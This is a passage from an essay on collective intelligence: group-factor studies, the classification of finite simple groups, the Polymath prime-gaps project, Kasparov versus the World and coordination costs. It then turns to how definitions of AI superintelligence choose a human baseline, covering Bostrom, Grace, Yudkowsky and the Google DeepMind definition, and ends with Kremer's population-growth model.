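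Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, disputed that any such factor exists. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reports that they reanalysed six samples and concluded that a general factor could not explain much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. They objected to the factor itself, not to its weak link with members' ability.

In *Smart groups of smart people*, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta challenged the finding that individual intelligence is only weakly linked to group performance. In their three studies with 312 people, individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences in group performance, and effectively all of the differences when Bates and Gupta combined two of the studies in one statistical model. Turn-taking and the share of women in a group made no significant difference.

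Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* and again found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together best predicted its collective intelligence, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's composition. Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the researchers work, describes the group's process as about twice as important as individual skill. Skill still matters substantially, and the two overlap, since a group that gives each job to whoever does it best has both a good process and able members.

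| Source | Sample | What members' ability explained |
|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues (2010) | 192 groups | About 2% of the group factor for average intelligence, 4% for the top member's |
| Bates and Gupta | 312 people | About 80% of group performance, or nearly all in the combined model |
| Rowe and colleagues | 366 groups | Less than 1% of performance on a separate task |
| Three earlier meta-analyses cited by Rowe and colleagues | Not pooled | About 8% of group performance |
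| Riedl and colleagues | 1,356 groups | About half as important as process |

These percentages are squared correlations, except for those from Bates and Gupta and from Riedl and colleagues. Bates and Gupta's figure is so much higher partly because their model tries to remove measurement error and the effects of particular tasks. Measurement error makes correlations look weaker, but correcting for it can't by itself raise 2% to 80%. If the tests of people and groups were each only 50% reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.15, so the correction would raise the share explained by ability from about 2% to only 9%.

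Small samples are another reason for the disagreement. In the first of the 2010 studies, the correlation between the group factor and the top member's intelligence was 0.27, which was not statistically significant. But with 40 groups, the true value could have been anywhere from about zero to 0.5. Rowe and colleagues estimate that around 80% of the studies they reviewed were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

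They also found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least partly. One independent study, *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* by Barlow and Alan Dennis, found no general factor among groups that communicated by text. *High-performing teams* found no significant link between group intelligence and turn-taking, reading emotions or the share of women. The pooled analysis by Riedl and colleagues is large, but Woolley is a co-author, so it doesn't settle the matter. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) has since revised the model, finding that the same 22 studies fit better with three separate components, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, under the general factor.

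The evidence that a group's performance carries over from one task to another is reasonable for similar tasks and weak for very different ones. The evidence that members' ability hardly matters is worse, because it rests on small studies and the earlier meta-analyses found a modest but clear effect. Ability probably also matters more on some tasks than others. A group can type a text badly because its members get in one another's way, but it can't solve an equation if none of them knows algebra.

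## Large collaborations: what thousands can do that one person cannot

More than a hundred mathematicians spent about thirty years proving a single theorem, the classification of the finite simple groups. The proof is spread over some 500 journal articles. Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* puts its length at 15,000 pages, and other counts run from 10,000 to 20,000. The proof is probably the strongest case of a group solving an intellectual problem that none of its members could have solved alone.

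In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups, which don't break down into smaller ones, are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem lists every finite simple group. Nearly all belong to a few infinite families, but 26 do not. The largest of these 26, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ operations.

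### How a hundred people shared one proof

The proof supposes that some simple groups are missing from the list and considers the smallest one. Any simple group inside it is smaller, so it must be on the list, which severely limits what the missing group can look like. Mathematicians divided the remaining possibilities into cases, and different people showed that each case leads either to a contradiction or to a group already on the list.

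In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson finished one of the first large pieces of the classification of finite simple groups. Their 255-page proof showed that every such group has an even number of elements, except the cyclic groups of odd prime size. Other mathematicians could then use the result without working through the proof. Mathematical work is unusually easy to divide among people because a proved statement is so much shorter than its proof.

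The classification of finite simple groups had no overall plan until Daniel Gorenstein proposed one in the 1970s. Gorenstein called the effort the "Thirty Years War", according to Solomon's insider history, *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (1995). The list of groups grew while mathematicians were trying to prove it complete, and they found 21 of the 26 exceptions between 1965 and the mid-1970s.

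One case in the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the "quasithin" groups, depended on a long manuscript that its author had never completed. MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* quotes the group theorist Michael Aschbacher on the common belief that mathematicians had nevertheless finished the proof around 1980. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith spent seven years on this gap, according to Plus Magazine. Their solution fills 1,200 pages in two volumes, which Ronan, in *The Classification*, dates to November 2004. They found no new groups. A new group would have disproved the theorem, which others had relied on for two decades.

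In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig asked who knows a result when no one person has all the evidence for it. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for every part. Hardwig thought we must accept either that people can know something by trusting others who have the evidence, or that only the community knows it. The classification raises the same question. *Mathematicians Complete the Classification of All Finite Simple Groups* says one person is unlikely ever to review the whole proof, although AI agents produced a computer-checked version in October 2026.

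A specialist who checked five pages a day, 250 days a year, could check all 15,000 pages in 12 years. Few people would spend a third of a career that way, so mathematicians trusted one another, and the quasithin gap shows how that can go wrong.

### Research by blog comment

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a research problem together by posting small contributions in public. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem. It implies, roughly, that anyone who fills a fixed share of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians already had a difficult proof, and Gowers wanted an elementary one.

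He declared success after about six weeks, according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath 2014), a collection of recollections by participants, who share the pen name D.H.J. Polymath. More than two dozen people had written 800 substantive comments, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA 2009). The physicist Michael Nielsen counted 23 notable contributors. That is a lot for a mathematics paper, but Scientific American's *Project Polymath* reports that six people did most of the work.

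Later Polymath projects had mixed results. One sought a faster way to find large primes and produced a modest partial result. Several others stalled after promising starts.

The eighth project worked on gaps between primes. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, such as 11 and 13, but no one has proved it. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved the first result with any fixed limit, showing that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 70 million.

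Zhang's proof uses patterns of k whole numbers. A pattern like (0, 2, 4) won't work, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3, but (0, 2, 6) doesn't have this problem. Zhang showed that if k is 3,500,000, one can slide a suitable pattern along the number line and find at least two primes in it infinitely often. The two primes can't be further apart than the width of the pattern, so one can lower the bound by making the argument work for a smaller k or by finding a narrower pattern for the same k.

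The participants split into five groups. Three worked on parts of Zhang's estimates of how evenly primes are distributed, the fourth turned those estimates into a value of k, and the fifth looked for narrow patterns. Terence Tao, who led the project, compared it to a factory production line. For several weeks, advances at one end produced a new bound at the other every day.

| Bound | Date | Who | Main advance |
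|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | May 2013 | Yitang Zhang | First finite bound |
| 4,680 | Summer 2013 | Polymath | Sharper estimates, k reduced to 632, narrower patterns |
| 600 | Late 2013 | James Maynard | New method that doesn't need Zhang's estimates |
| 246 | Spring 2014 | Polymath, with Maynard | Maynard's method extended, heavier computation |
| 240 | August 2026 | Julia Stadlmann | Maynard's method combined with estimates like Zhang's |

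### What the crowd added

The crowd's first phase cut the bound by a factor of about 15,000, while Maynard cut it by a factor of 7.8 and the crowd's second phase by 2.4. These factors overstate the crowd's share of the work, because Zhang had not tried to get a small number. Within about two weeks, other people had removed more than ten million from his bound with minor adjustments.

A better test is to ask what would have happened without each contribution. Without Maynard, the project's bound would probably have stayed near 4,680 for some time, since the participants saw little room for improvement and were already writing up their results. Maynard's method would still have given a bound of 600 without the project's first phase. Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, calls the new proof much simpler than Zhang's. Axiom Math's *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*,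 a computer-checked proof of the bound of 246, takes its central argument from Maynard and only a refinement and a numerical calculation from the project.

Maynard had been avoiding the project so as not to compete with it, though he did read some of its posts while studying Zhang's paper. He returned to an idea he'd had months earlier and saw how to get past the obstacle that had stopped him. The idea needed an exceptional person, but Maynard wasn't the only one who could have had it. Tao was independently reaching similar conclusions, much as Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus.

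Tao made a similar distinction. *Strength in numbers* (2014) quotes him as saying that crowds do well on problems that split into independent parts within reach of known techniques, and that projects needing "a genuinely new idea" had not been very successful.

The crowd contributed expertise as well as speed. Andrew Sutherland, who knew little about this branch of number theory, recognised the search for narrow patterns as the kind of computing problem he was good at. Four experts on one of Zhang's estimates brought in a simpler approach, and one of them, Philippe Michel, thinks they would otherwise have forgotten about it. The first phase produced a 163-page paper, and no participant had to absorb all of it during the research.

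Some of that work also proved useful much later. Stadlmann's *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026) adapted the first phase's estimates, which Maynard's method had made unnecessary for this bound, and combined them with that method to lower the bound to 240. AI systems soon lowered it further, and on 4 September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, prompted by the mathematician Romyar Sharifi, reached 182 in *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026).

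### Fifty thousand people against Kasparov

In 1999 Microsoft arranged a chess game between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a "World" team that anyone could join by voting on its moves. Each side had a day to reply, and the World team played whichever move got the most votes. Microsoft counted more than 58,000 voters over four months. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the world*, reports that Kasparov spent more energy on this game than on any other in his career, and often couldn't tell who was winning. It wasn't quite one man against the crowd, because he also had advisers and a strong chess program, and could read the World's discussions.

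*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that about 5,000 people voted on a typical World move, and at least 90% of them saw only the recommendations of four young coaches. Between 10 and 20 regular analysts did much of the serious work on a bulletin board. One coach, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected their ideas in a public tree of moves and replies. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played what she recommended.

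Voting is good at eliminating silly moves. Suppose half of 5,000 voters pick at random from 30 moves and the other half divide evenly between two sensible ones. Each sensible move gets about 1,330 votes and each silly one about 80. But the vote doesn't help choose between the two sensible moves, and that kind of choice decided the game. On move 51 the World narrowly voted for an inferior move, amid claims that people had voted more than once. On move 52 it followed two other coaches instead of Krush and lost valuable time. Two moves later it made the mistake that made its position theoretically lost. On move 58 an email failure kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

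Nielsen argues that the World played better than any of its members could have. But a chess player who commented on his essay thought that two or three ordinary grandmasters could match Kasparov if they analysed together and had a day for each move, because slow play removes much of a champion's advantage. Nobody ran the obvious comparison, a game at the same pace between Kasparov and the World's best player alone.

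Later crowds have done both better and worse. Viswanathan Anand, a former world chess champion, beat about 70,000 people in 2024 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). In 2025 more than 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen to a draw (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess*).

### Which tasks divide

A crowd playing chess has to avoid a losing mistake on every move, because it can't take a move back. If it succeeds 99% of the time, its chance of getting through 62 moves is 0.99⁶², or about 54%. At 98%, the chance falls to 29%. The prime-gaps project could tolerate far more mistakes, because its members kept whatever lowered the bound and dropped the rest. When one member, Gergely Harcos, posted several proofs of an inequality that turned out to be false, the others lost only some reading time.

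Chess moves also depend on one another, so one group can't plan move 30 while another decides move 29. Analysts can divide the possible replies to a single move, as Krush's did, but someone still has to combine their results before the deadline. A proof by cases is easier to divide, because someone can settle one case without knowing how the others turn out.

It may not be possible to divide the work of finding a new idea if the idea only occurs to someone who has all the relevant pieces in mind. Having more people still helps, because the more people who try separately, the more likely it is that one of them succeeds. When the world's number theorists found the method behind the bound of 600, they worked more like a nominal group (people trying separately) than a team.

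### The cost of coordination

If everyone in a group of n people has to stay in touch with everyone else, the number of channels is

n(n − 1) / 2

The third column of the table assumes that each channel takes ten minutes a week. The last column assumes that one person must do a tenth of the work and that the rest can be split evenly among the group, with no time lost to talking. A group of n people then works 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n) times as fast as one person.

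| People | Channels | Each person's time spent in contact | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 40 minutes a week | 3.6 times |
| 50 | 1,225 | 8 hours a week | 8.5 times |
| 500 | 124,750 | 83 hours a week | 9.8 times |

Large organisations avoid most of these channels. If 500 people work in 50 teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 50 × 45 + 1,225 = 3,475 channels. But anything one team knows must pass through two leaders to reach another, and the hidden-profile experiments showed that groups easily overlook facts that only one person has. Polymath used a public blog instead. Contributors could reach everyone with a single post, but at its peak the prime-gaps project produced about fifty comments a day for each of them to read.

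Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, described another drawback in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Suppose four programmers have 20 person-weeks of work left, so they'll finish in five weeks. Four newcomers join, and training each one takes up all of one programmer's time for three weeks. All eight then need another two and a half weeks, so they finish half a week later than the original four would have. With 40 person-weeks left, the newcomers would have saved two weeks. Brooks admitted that his law was an oversimplification, and it applies best when the deadline is close.

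### Why science moved to teams

Despite these costs, scientists increasingly work in teams. In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. By 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Some of the advantage may come from better funding, or from having more authors to publicise the work, so the comparison doesn't show that the same scientists would have done worse alone.

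Jones attributes the trend to the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, newcomers must study longer or learn a smaller part of it, and people who know less of a field need partners. He found that American inventors were getting their first patent at a later age, specialising more, and working in larger teams. Among Nobel laureates and other noted innovators, the average age at their great achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

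Large teams seem to do a different kind of work from small ones. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans scored more than 65 million papers, patents and software products for disruption with the formula

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite only the paper itself, b the number that cite both the paper and its sources, and c the number that cite only its sources. A paper with a = 60, b = 30 and c = 10 scores 0.3. Scores fell steadily as teams grew. Papers by 50 authors ranked about 70 percentiles lower than papers by a single author. Large teams mostly developed recent, popular ideas, while small teams drew more on older and neglected ones.

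Work with a low disruption score may still be beyond what one person could do. The paper that announced the first detection of gravitational waves, in 2016, had about a thousand authors and scored as one of the least disruptive. It confirmed a prediction that Einstein had made alone a century earlier, but he could not have built the detectors. Small teams may also choose different problems, so splitting up a large team wouldn't necessarily make its members more original.

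### Could one person do it all with enough time?

Individual people did every step of the classification, so one could argue that a single person with unlimited time could have done all of it, and that collaboration only ever saves time.

A proof can be too long for one person to write in a lifetime. Aschbacher and Smith wrote 1,200 pages in seven years, or about 86 pages a year each. At that rate, one person would need 175 years to write the 15,000 pages of the original proof. University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* describes a small team that is writing a new, unified proof. If that takes 5,000 pages, one person could write it in 58 years, about the length of a working life. But the team already knows the answer and which methods work, because a hundred people worked these out first.

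Writing makes limited memory a less serious problem, since nobody has to keep 15,000 pages in their head. A lone mathematician would still have to remember what the notes contain and notice when a decades-old result solves the current problem. In a community, someone else may spot the connection. When the prime-gaps project solved one of its optimisation problems, a participant quickly pointed out that others had already published the solution.

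**Specialised training.** Suppose a project needs 12 specialties and each takes five years to learn. One person would spend 60 years training before starting work, and by then their knowledge of the first specialty would be out of date. This limit is hardest to get around in work such as surgery or glassblowing, where people lose skills they don't practise.

The objection would be right about the classification, and about most other purely intellectual problems, if people were immortal and had perfect memories. An AI that thought thousands of times faster than a person would also escape the limit of a human lifespan, which is why writers on superintelligence distinguish speed from collective ability. But the hundred mathematicians together could solve more than any real person working alone.

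**Simultaneous action.** One person can't be in two places at once, even with unlimited time. On 3 June 1769 Venus passed in front of the sun, which it would not do again until 1874. Astronomers wanted to time the crossing from places far apart, because the differences would let them calculate the distance to the sun. James Cook's expedition watched from Tahiti and Maximilian Hell from Arctic Norway.

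## Which human baseline to measure AI against

A hundred mathematicians can prove more together than the best of them can alone. An AI system could therefore be better than any living mathematician and still achieve less than mathematicians do as a group. Definitions of advanced AI differ on whether a system has to outperform the best individual or the whole group.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

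In 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues report in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). The table compares this with what people could do, assuming for illustration that an expert translates 200 lines a day and the fastest programmer alive translates 1,000.

| Baseline | Time needed | How the AI compares |
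|---|---|---|
| Median person | Can't do it without training | Does something the person can't |
| Expert | 10 years | About 250 times as fast |
| Best person | 2 years | About 50 times as fast |
| Organisation with 500 experts | 5 working days, if the work divides perfectly | About half as fast |
| All of humanity | Unknown | Depends on whether the people who built the AI count |

In practice, 500 programmers would lose so much time coordinating that the AI would probably beat them. But its advantage would still be speed, since one expert could have finished the job eventually.

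The median person is a low bar for specialised work, because most people can't read an X-ray or draft a contract. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, nevertheless define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of those tasks.

"The best person" can mean the best individual overall or the best person at each task. Some definitions of superintelligence require an AI to beat every human at almost every mental task, which no human could do. Terence Tao, for example, would beat Magnus Carlsen at number theory but lose to him at chess. These definitions in effect compare the AI with a team of champions that always gives each task to its best member. A system with expert ability in every field would fail this test, even though it would know more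 than any living person. Genewein and colleagues place such a system between AGI and superintelligence.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer should compare an AI with the people it would otherwise hire. A government worried about losing control of an AI should compare it with the organisations that would have to stop it. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* suggested a large scientific institute, a national state, and all the science of the past hundred years as baselines. The commenter thought an AI would probably have to match at least the institute before it could improve itself.

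### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), describes three ways in which a system could far exceed human intelligence:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, its performance across many very general domains must vastly exceed "that of any current cognitive system".
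- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent in kind, as EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* puts it. Bostrom compares the difference to the one between humans and other animals.

Today's companies and governments don't count as collective superintelligences, because the definition requires a system to far outperform current systems, which include them. Bostrom sets this threshold by the early twenty-first century, and says that by Pleistocene standards, present-day humanity might be close to superintelligent.

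*Superintelligence 5*, from Katja Grace's 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his distinction between the direct and indirect reach of three forms of superintelligence. Their direct reach differs because each form is better suited to some tasks than to others, but their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually create the other two. The claim about indirect reach is plausible only if the system has enough time and resources and can invent what it lacks.

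### Could one fast mind replace a group?

Grace argues that a single fast mind could do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. A group can share a task only if the task can be divided, its members have to spend time communicating, and they can't finish an indivisible piece faster than one of them could alone. A fast mind has none of these problems. One ten times as fast as a normal person would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

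The obvious objection to treating ten people as equivalent to one person thinking ten times as fast is that different people think of different approaches. Suppose that only one person in ten would ever think of the approach that solves a certain problem. Ten people chosen at random have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ chance, or about 65%, of including someone who would. One person thinking ten times as fast still has only a 10% chance, because speed doesn't help someone who would never think of the right approach.

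Grace anticipated this objection and replied that a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. That is a good answer when the mind can learn those approaches from books. If a project needs 12 specialties that each take a person five years to learn, a mind running a thousand times as fast could learn them all in about 22 days.

Grace's argument is weaker when knowledge comes from slow events in the world. A fast-thinking doctor would still have to wait ten years to learn how today's patients were doing by then, and in that time a hundred ordinary doctors could observe far more patients. The fast-thinking doctor could collect reports from all of them, but would then be relying on a group. The argument therefore works for pure thought, and less well for anything that requires many people to observe or act at the same time.

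Grace also asked how much more intelligent groups become as they add people, but couldn't find much of an answer. Phil Goetz, commenting on her post, said he had found that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. If so, the extra scientists barely increased the total rate of advances. Goetz blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't keep up with most of what others publish.

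Another commenter, who worked on graphene, thought the problems had become harder. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but a few years later a publishable experiment required stacking extremely clean layers of material and then destroying the base underneath them.

Goetz's count can't show that the extra scientists achieved nothing, because a list of the greatest discoveries stays about the same length no matter how many discoveries people make.

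### Are organisations already superintelligent?

The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk in November 2025 in which he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own". He also described kaizen, a system that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. Managers taught factory workers about the whole production process to help them improve their own part of it. No one could teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers had to judge what was worth sharing.

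Weyl is right that organisations can do things no individual can. But his standard is much lower than Bostrom's, which requires a large advantage in nearly every domain. He also cares less about whether a system can complete tasks as a human would than about whether it monitors itself and responds to information by its own logic, which an organisation could do without outperforming anyone.

Others have compared corporations with AI because both pursue goals. Kuipers (2012) calls corporations intelligent agents that already share the planet with us. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) agrees that corporations and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers, though it rejects much of an essay by Ted Chiang that likens superintelligent AI to capitalism. But pursuing a goal doesn't make a corporation good at reaching it, and many companies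 go bankrupt.

AI Impacts gives more modest examples. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one (a gain in breadth), and a hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any of its doctors (a gain in reach). It also lists experiments in which groups mostly did better than individuals. In a 1938 experiment, groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them, perhaps because every word in a new crossword has to fit with the others.

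### Yudkowsky's case against corporations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that corporations are superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, published on Arbital, gives the example of Boeing, which can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design.

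Yudkowsky also cites Kasparov's victory over the World as evidence about tasks that are hard to divide among people, but the game is weak evidence because the World lost partly through a disputed vote and a missing email. Small groups have beaten their best members at code-breaking, which is also hard to divide. The evidence does support the narrower claim that groups rarely beat their best member by a wide margin on tasks that are hard to divide.

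DeepMind, a company founded in 2010, complicated the Go example in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind's employees couldn't combine their skill at choosing moves, but they could divide the work of building a machine to choose them. If Yudkowsky replied that the machine won, not the company, he would be excluding tools, and by that rule Boeing's engineers would have to design their airliner without computers.

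**Combining insights.** Suppose the quality of people's ideas for a strategy follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 10 independent ideas will score about 65 on average, the best of 1,000 about 82, and the best of 10,000 about 89. A company that only picks its best idea therefore gains less from each additional hire, and gains nothing if its managers can't recognise the best idea.

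People can also improve one another's ideas, as the participants in the prime-gaps project did. Yudkowsky accepts that prediction markets can combine forecasts about events whose outcomes will soon be known. He seems right that nobody has a comparable method for strategies, but that doesn't mean groups never produce a better strategy than any member would have alone.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* makes a similar argument about quality, that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity. Nobody can test this, and a real organisation would try to hire Einstein. He also needed help with the geometry from his friend Marcel Grossmann. One commenter thinks that ordinary minds, if organised cleverly enough, could imitate a greater mind, but nobody has shown how.

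Yudkowsky's strongest premise concerns speed. AISafety.info points out that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute, or play great chess at one second per move. A company can respond quickly to a shoplifter, as Grace notes, but only because it worked out its procedures beforehand and has an employee there to follow them.

In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky calls an agent "efficient" relative to a person if it never makes an error that the person could have predicted. Corporations fail this test. Their share prices often rise when they fire a chief executive, which suggests that investors had already noticed that keeping the executive was a mistake.

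The evidence is good, but the test is too strict for deciding what counts as superhuman. The same article says that people could sometimes improve on the moves of chess programs that were far better than any human. A system could therefore outperform everyone and still fail the test. A commenter adds that an AI's economic value and the safety problems it poses don't suddenly change when it passes this threshold.

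Weyl and Yudkowsky disagree more about what to call organisations' abilities than about what those abilities are. Both could accept that a corporation has greater reach than any employee but reacts no faster.

### Google DeepMind's definition

Genewein and colleagues avoid this dispute by requiring ASI (artificial superintelligence) to outperform human organisations. An ASI must reliably do better than hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural artefacts available in 2010. It must also work faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". It must meet this standard in virtually all domains of human activity, so a system that excels only at Go or protein folding doesn't qualify.

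The ASI would have about one year, while 20,000 experts working for 10 years would put in 200,000 person-years, equal to 5,000 careers of 40 years each. With 50,000 experts, the total would be 500,000 person-years. The classification of the finite simple groups took about 3,000 person-years, assuming a hundred mathematicians worked full time for thirty years, so even 200,000 person-years is nearly 70 times as much.

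Genewein and colleagues also idealise the human group. Their baseline is the best result people could achieve, whether from the most able individual or from a group of the ideal size. This excludes process loss, so an AI could beat every real corporation and still not be an ASI. The definition is also hard to test, because nobody can assemble such a group for each problem.

An ASI wouldn't necessarily need better ideas than a human expert. If 20,000 AI experts each thought ten times as fast as a person, they could do 200,000 person-years of thinking in one year. They would match the human group if they coordinated equally well and had equally varied knowledge. But copies of a median-level AGI might fail for the same reason as the ten thousand average physicists.

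Some work can't go ten times faster. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years whoever runs it. Genewein and colleagues list such real-time limits themselves. The speed requirement therefore makes sense only for work that is limited by the speed of thinking.

### Why human performance is a moving target

The definition has a fixed date because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, people could in principle match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and using it. Genewein and colleagues think that people with the technology of 2010 could not do this in ten years.

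People in 2010 were still very well equipped. *SRG 4*, from the same reading group, lists writing, printing, faster communication, larger populations, trade and better government among the changes that have made organisations smarter. By 2010 people had all of these and the internet.

Ten years also gives people time to invent new tools. DeepMind built AlphaGo within six years of its founding in 2010, though with better chips than existed that year. If the imaginary experts may build specialised AI, an ASI has to play Go better than the best program they could make. Banning such programs would lower the baseline, but someone would have to decide which inventions to ban.

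Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with the help of a large group of people. Suppose experts score 60 on a set of problems, an AI scores 70, and the experts score 80 when they use the AI. The AI beats the unaided experts, but they aren't obsolete because their help adds ten points. If a later AI scores 90 alone and 94 with the experts' help, it does far better than the unaided experts but still not as well as experts who use it.

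This definition needs no fixed date, because the human side always has the latest AI. But people might add nothing only because they work badly with the system. Genewein and colleagues prefer their main definition partly because the word "obsolescence" is misleading. Even if people could no longer improve an ASI's work, they would still have to direct it towards results they found useful.

One commenter on *SRG 4* argued that an organisation of people and increasingly capable AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of that intelligence would come from the AI. In the example above, people contribute only 4 of the final 94 points. The combined score matters most for judging what society can do, but it is the wrong baseline for judging the AI because it counts the AI's own ability on the human side.

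### What no human group can do

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in a human group.

| Advantage | What AI systems can do | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Take in several books in seconds | Members divide up the reading |
| Processing speed | Think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once | More members, none of them faster |
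| Working memory and memorisation | Keep far more in mind and memorise much of the internet | Libraries and files that someone has to search |
| Substrate independence | Move to a better computer, perhaps while running | None |
| Lossless replication | Run exact copies, including everything the original has learned | Training a successor |
| Shared experience | Exchange full records of experience, or the learning signals themselves | Teaching, meetings and written reports |

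Large organisations already have some of these advantages in a weaker form. A research institute's library holds more than any scientist can remember, but someone still has to connect facts from different books. An AI with enough working memory could consider all those facts at once. This would help most with Yudkowsky's indivisible tasks, where adding people does little good.

Bandwidth affects how a group can organise itself. The plain text of a textbook that takes 31 hours to read aloud would cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about 14 milliseconds. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. A human executive who spent ten minutes with each of 100,000 employees would need more than eight years, at 2,000 working hours a year. Ten thousand copies of an AI could hold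 the same conversations in under two hours, though they would still have to combine what they had learned.

Copying and shared experience also remove much of the loss in people teaching one another. In Henrich's model, exact copying reduces both the average loss (α) and the variation between learners (β) to zero. Skills then don't decay, but learners also never improve on the expert by accident, so new ideas have to come from somewhere else. A shared record of another agent's decisions doesn't always give a system enough information to learn to make similar decisions itself.

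High-bandwidth communication may have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world because they can communicate so little of what they think. Machines that can exchange everything might not need such abstractions and might never develop them. Training on human writing, however, seems to pass on at least some of ours.

Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. Copying an AI model makes parallel work easy, but they consider it an open question whether copies of one model, perhaps with different instructions, can gain as much from working together as people with different knowledge do. Developers could instead train separate specialists and copy each of them as needed, which organisations cannot do with people.

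## What the past transitions imply about a jump from AI

Human progress seems to have sped up after farming, writing and industry. Several economists and AI researchers infer that AI could set off another acceleration, perhaps a very large one. That inference depends on knowing how fast people progressed in the distant past, and on AI resembling whatever caused the earlier accelerations.

### More people, more inventions

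Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tried to explain a million years of growth with two assumptions. One is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something that everybody can then use, so doubling the population doubles the rate at which technology improves. The other is that for most of history better technology fed more people without making them richer for long, so population grew as fast as technology allowed. Together they give

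growth rate of population = c × population

where c is a constant. In ordinary exponential growth, the rate stays the same however many people there are, but here it rises with their number. A population that starts out growing by 0.1% a year takes 500 years to double, 250 to double again and 125 to double a third time, and would be infinite after 1,000 years. Kremer avoids this impossible result by assuming that people eventually have fewer children as they get richer.

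| Date | World population (millions) | Growth per year over the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population figures and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The world's population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

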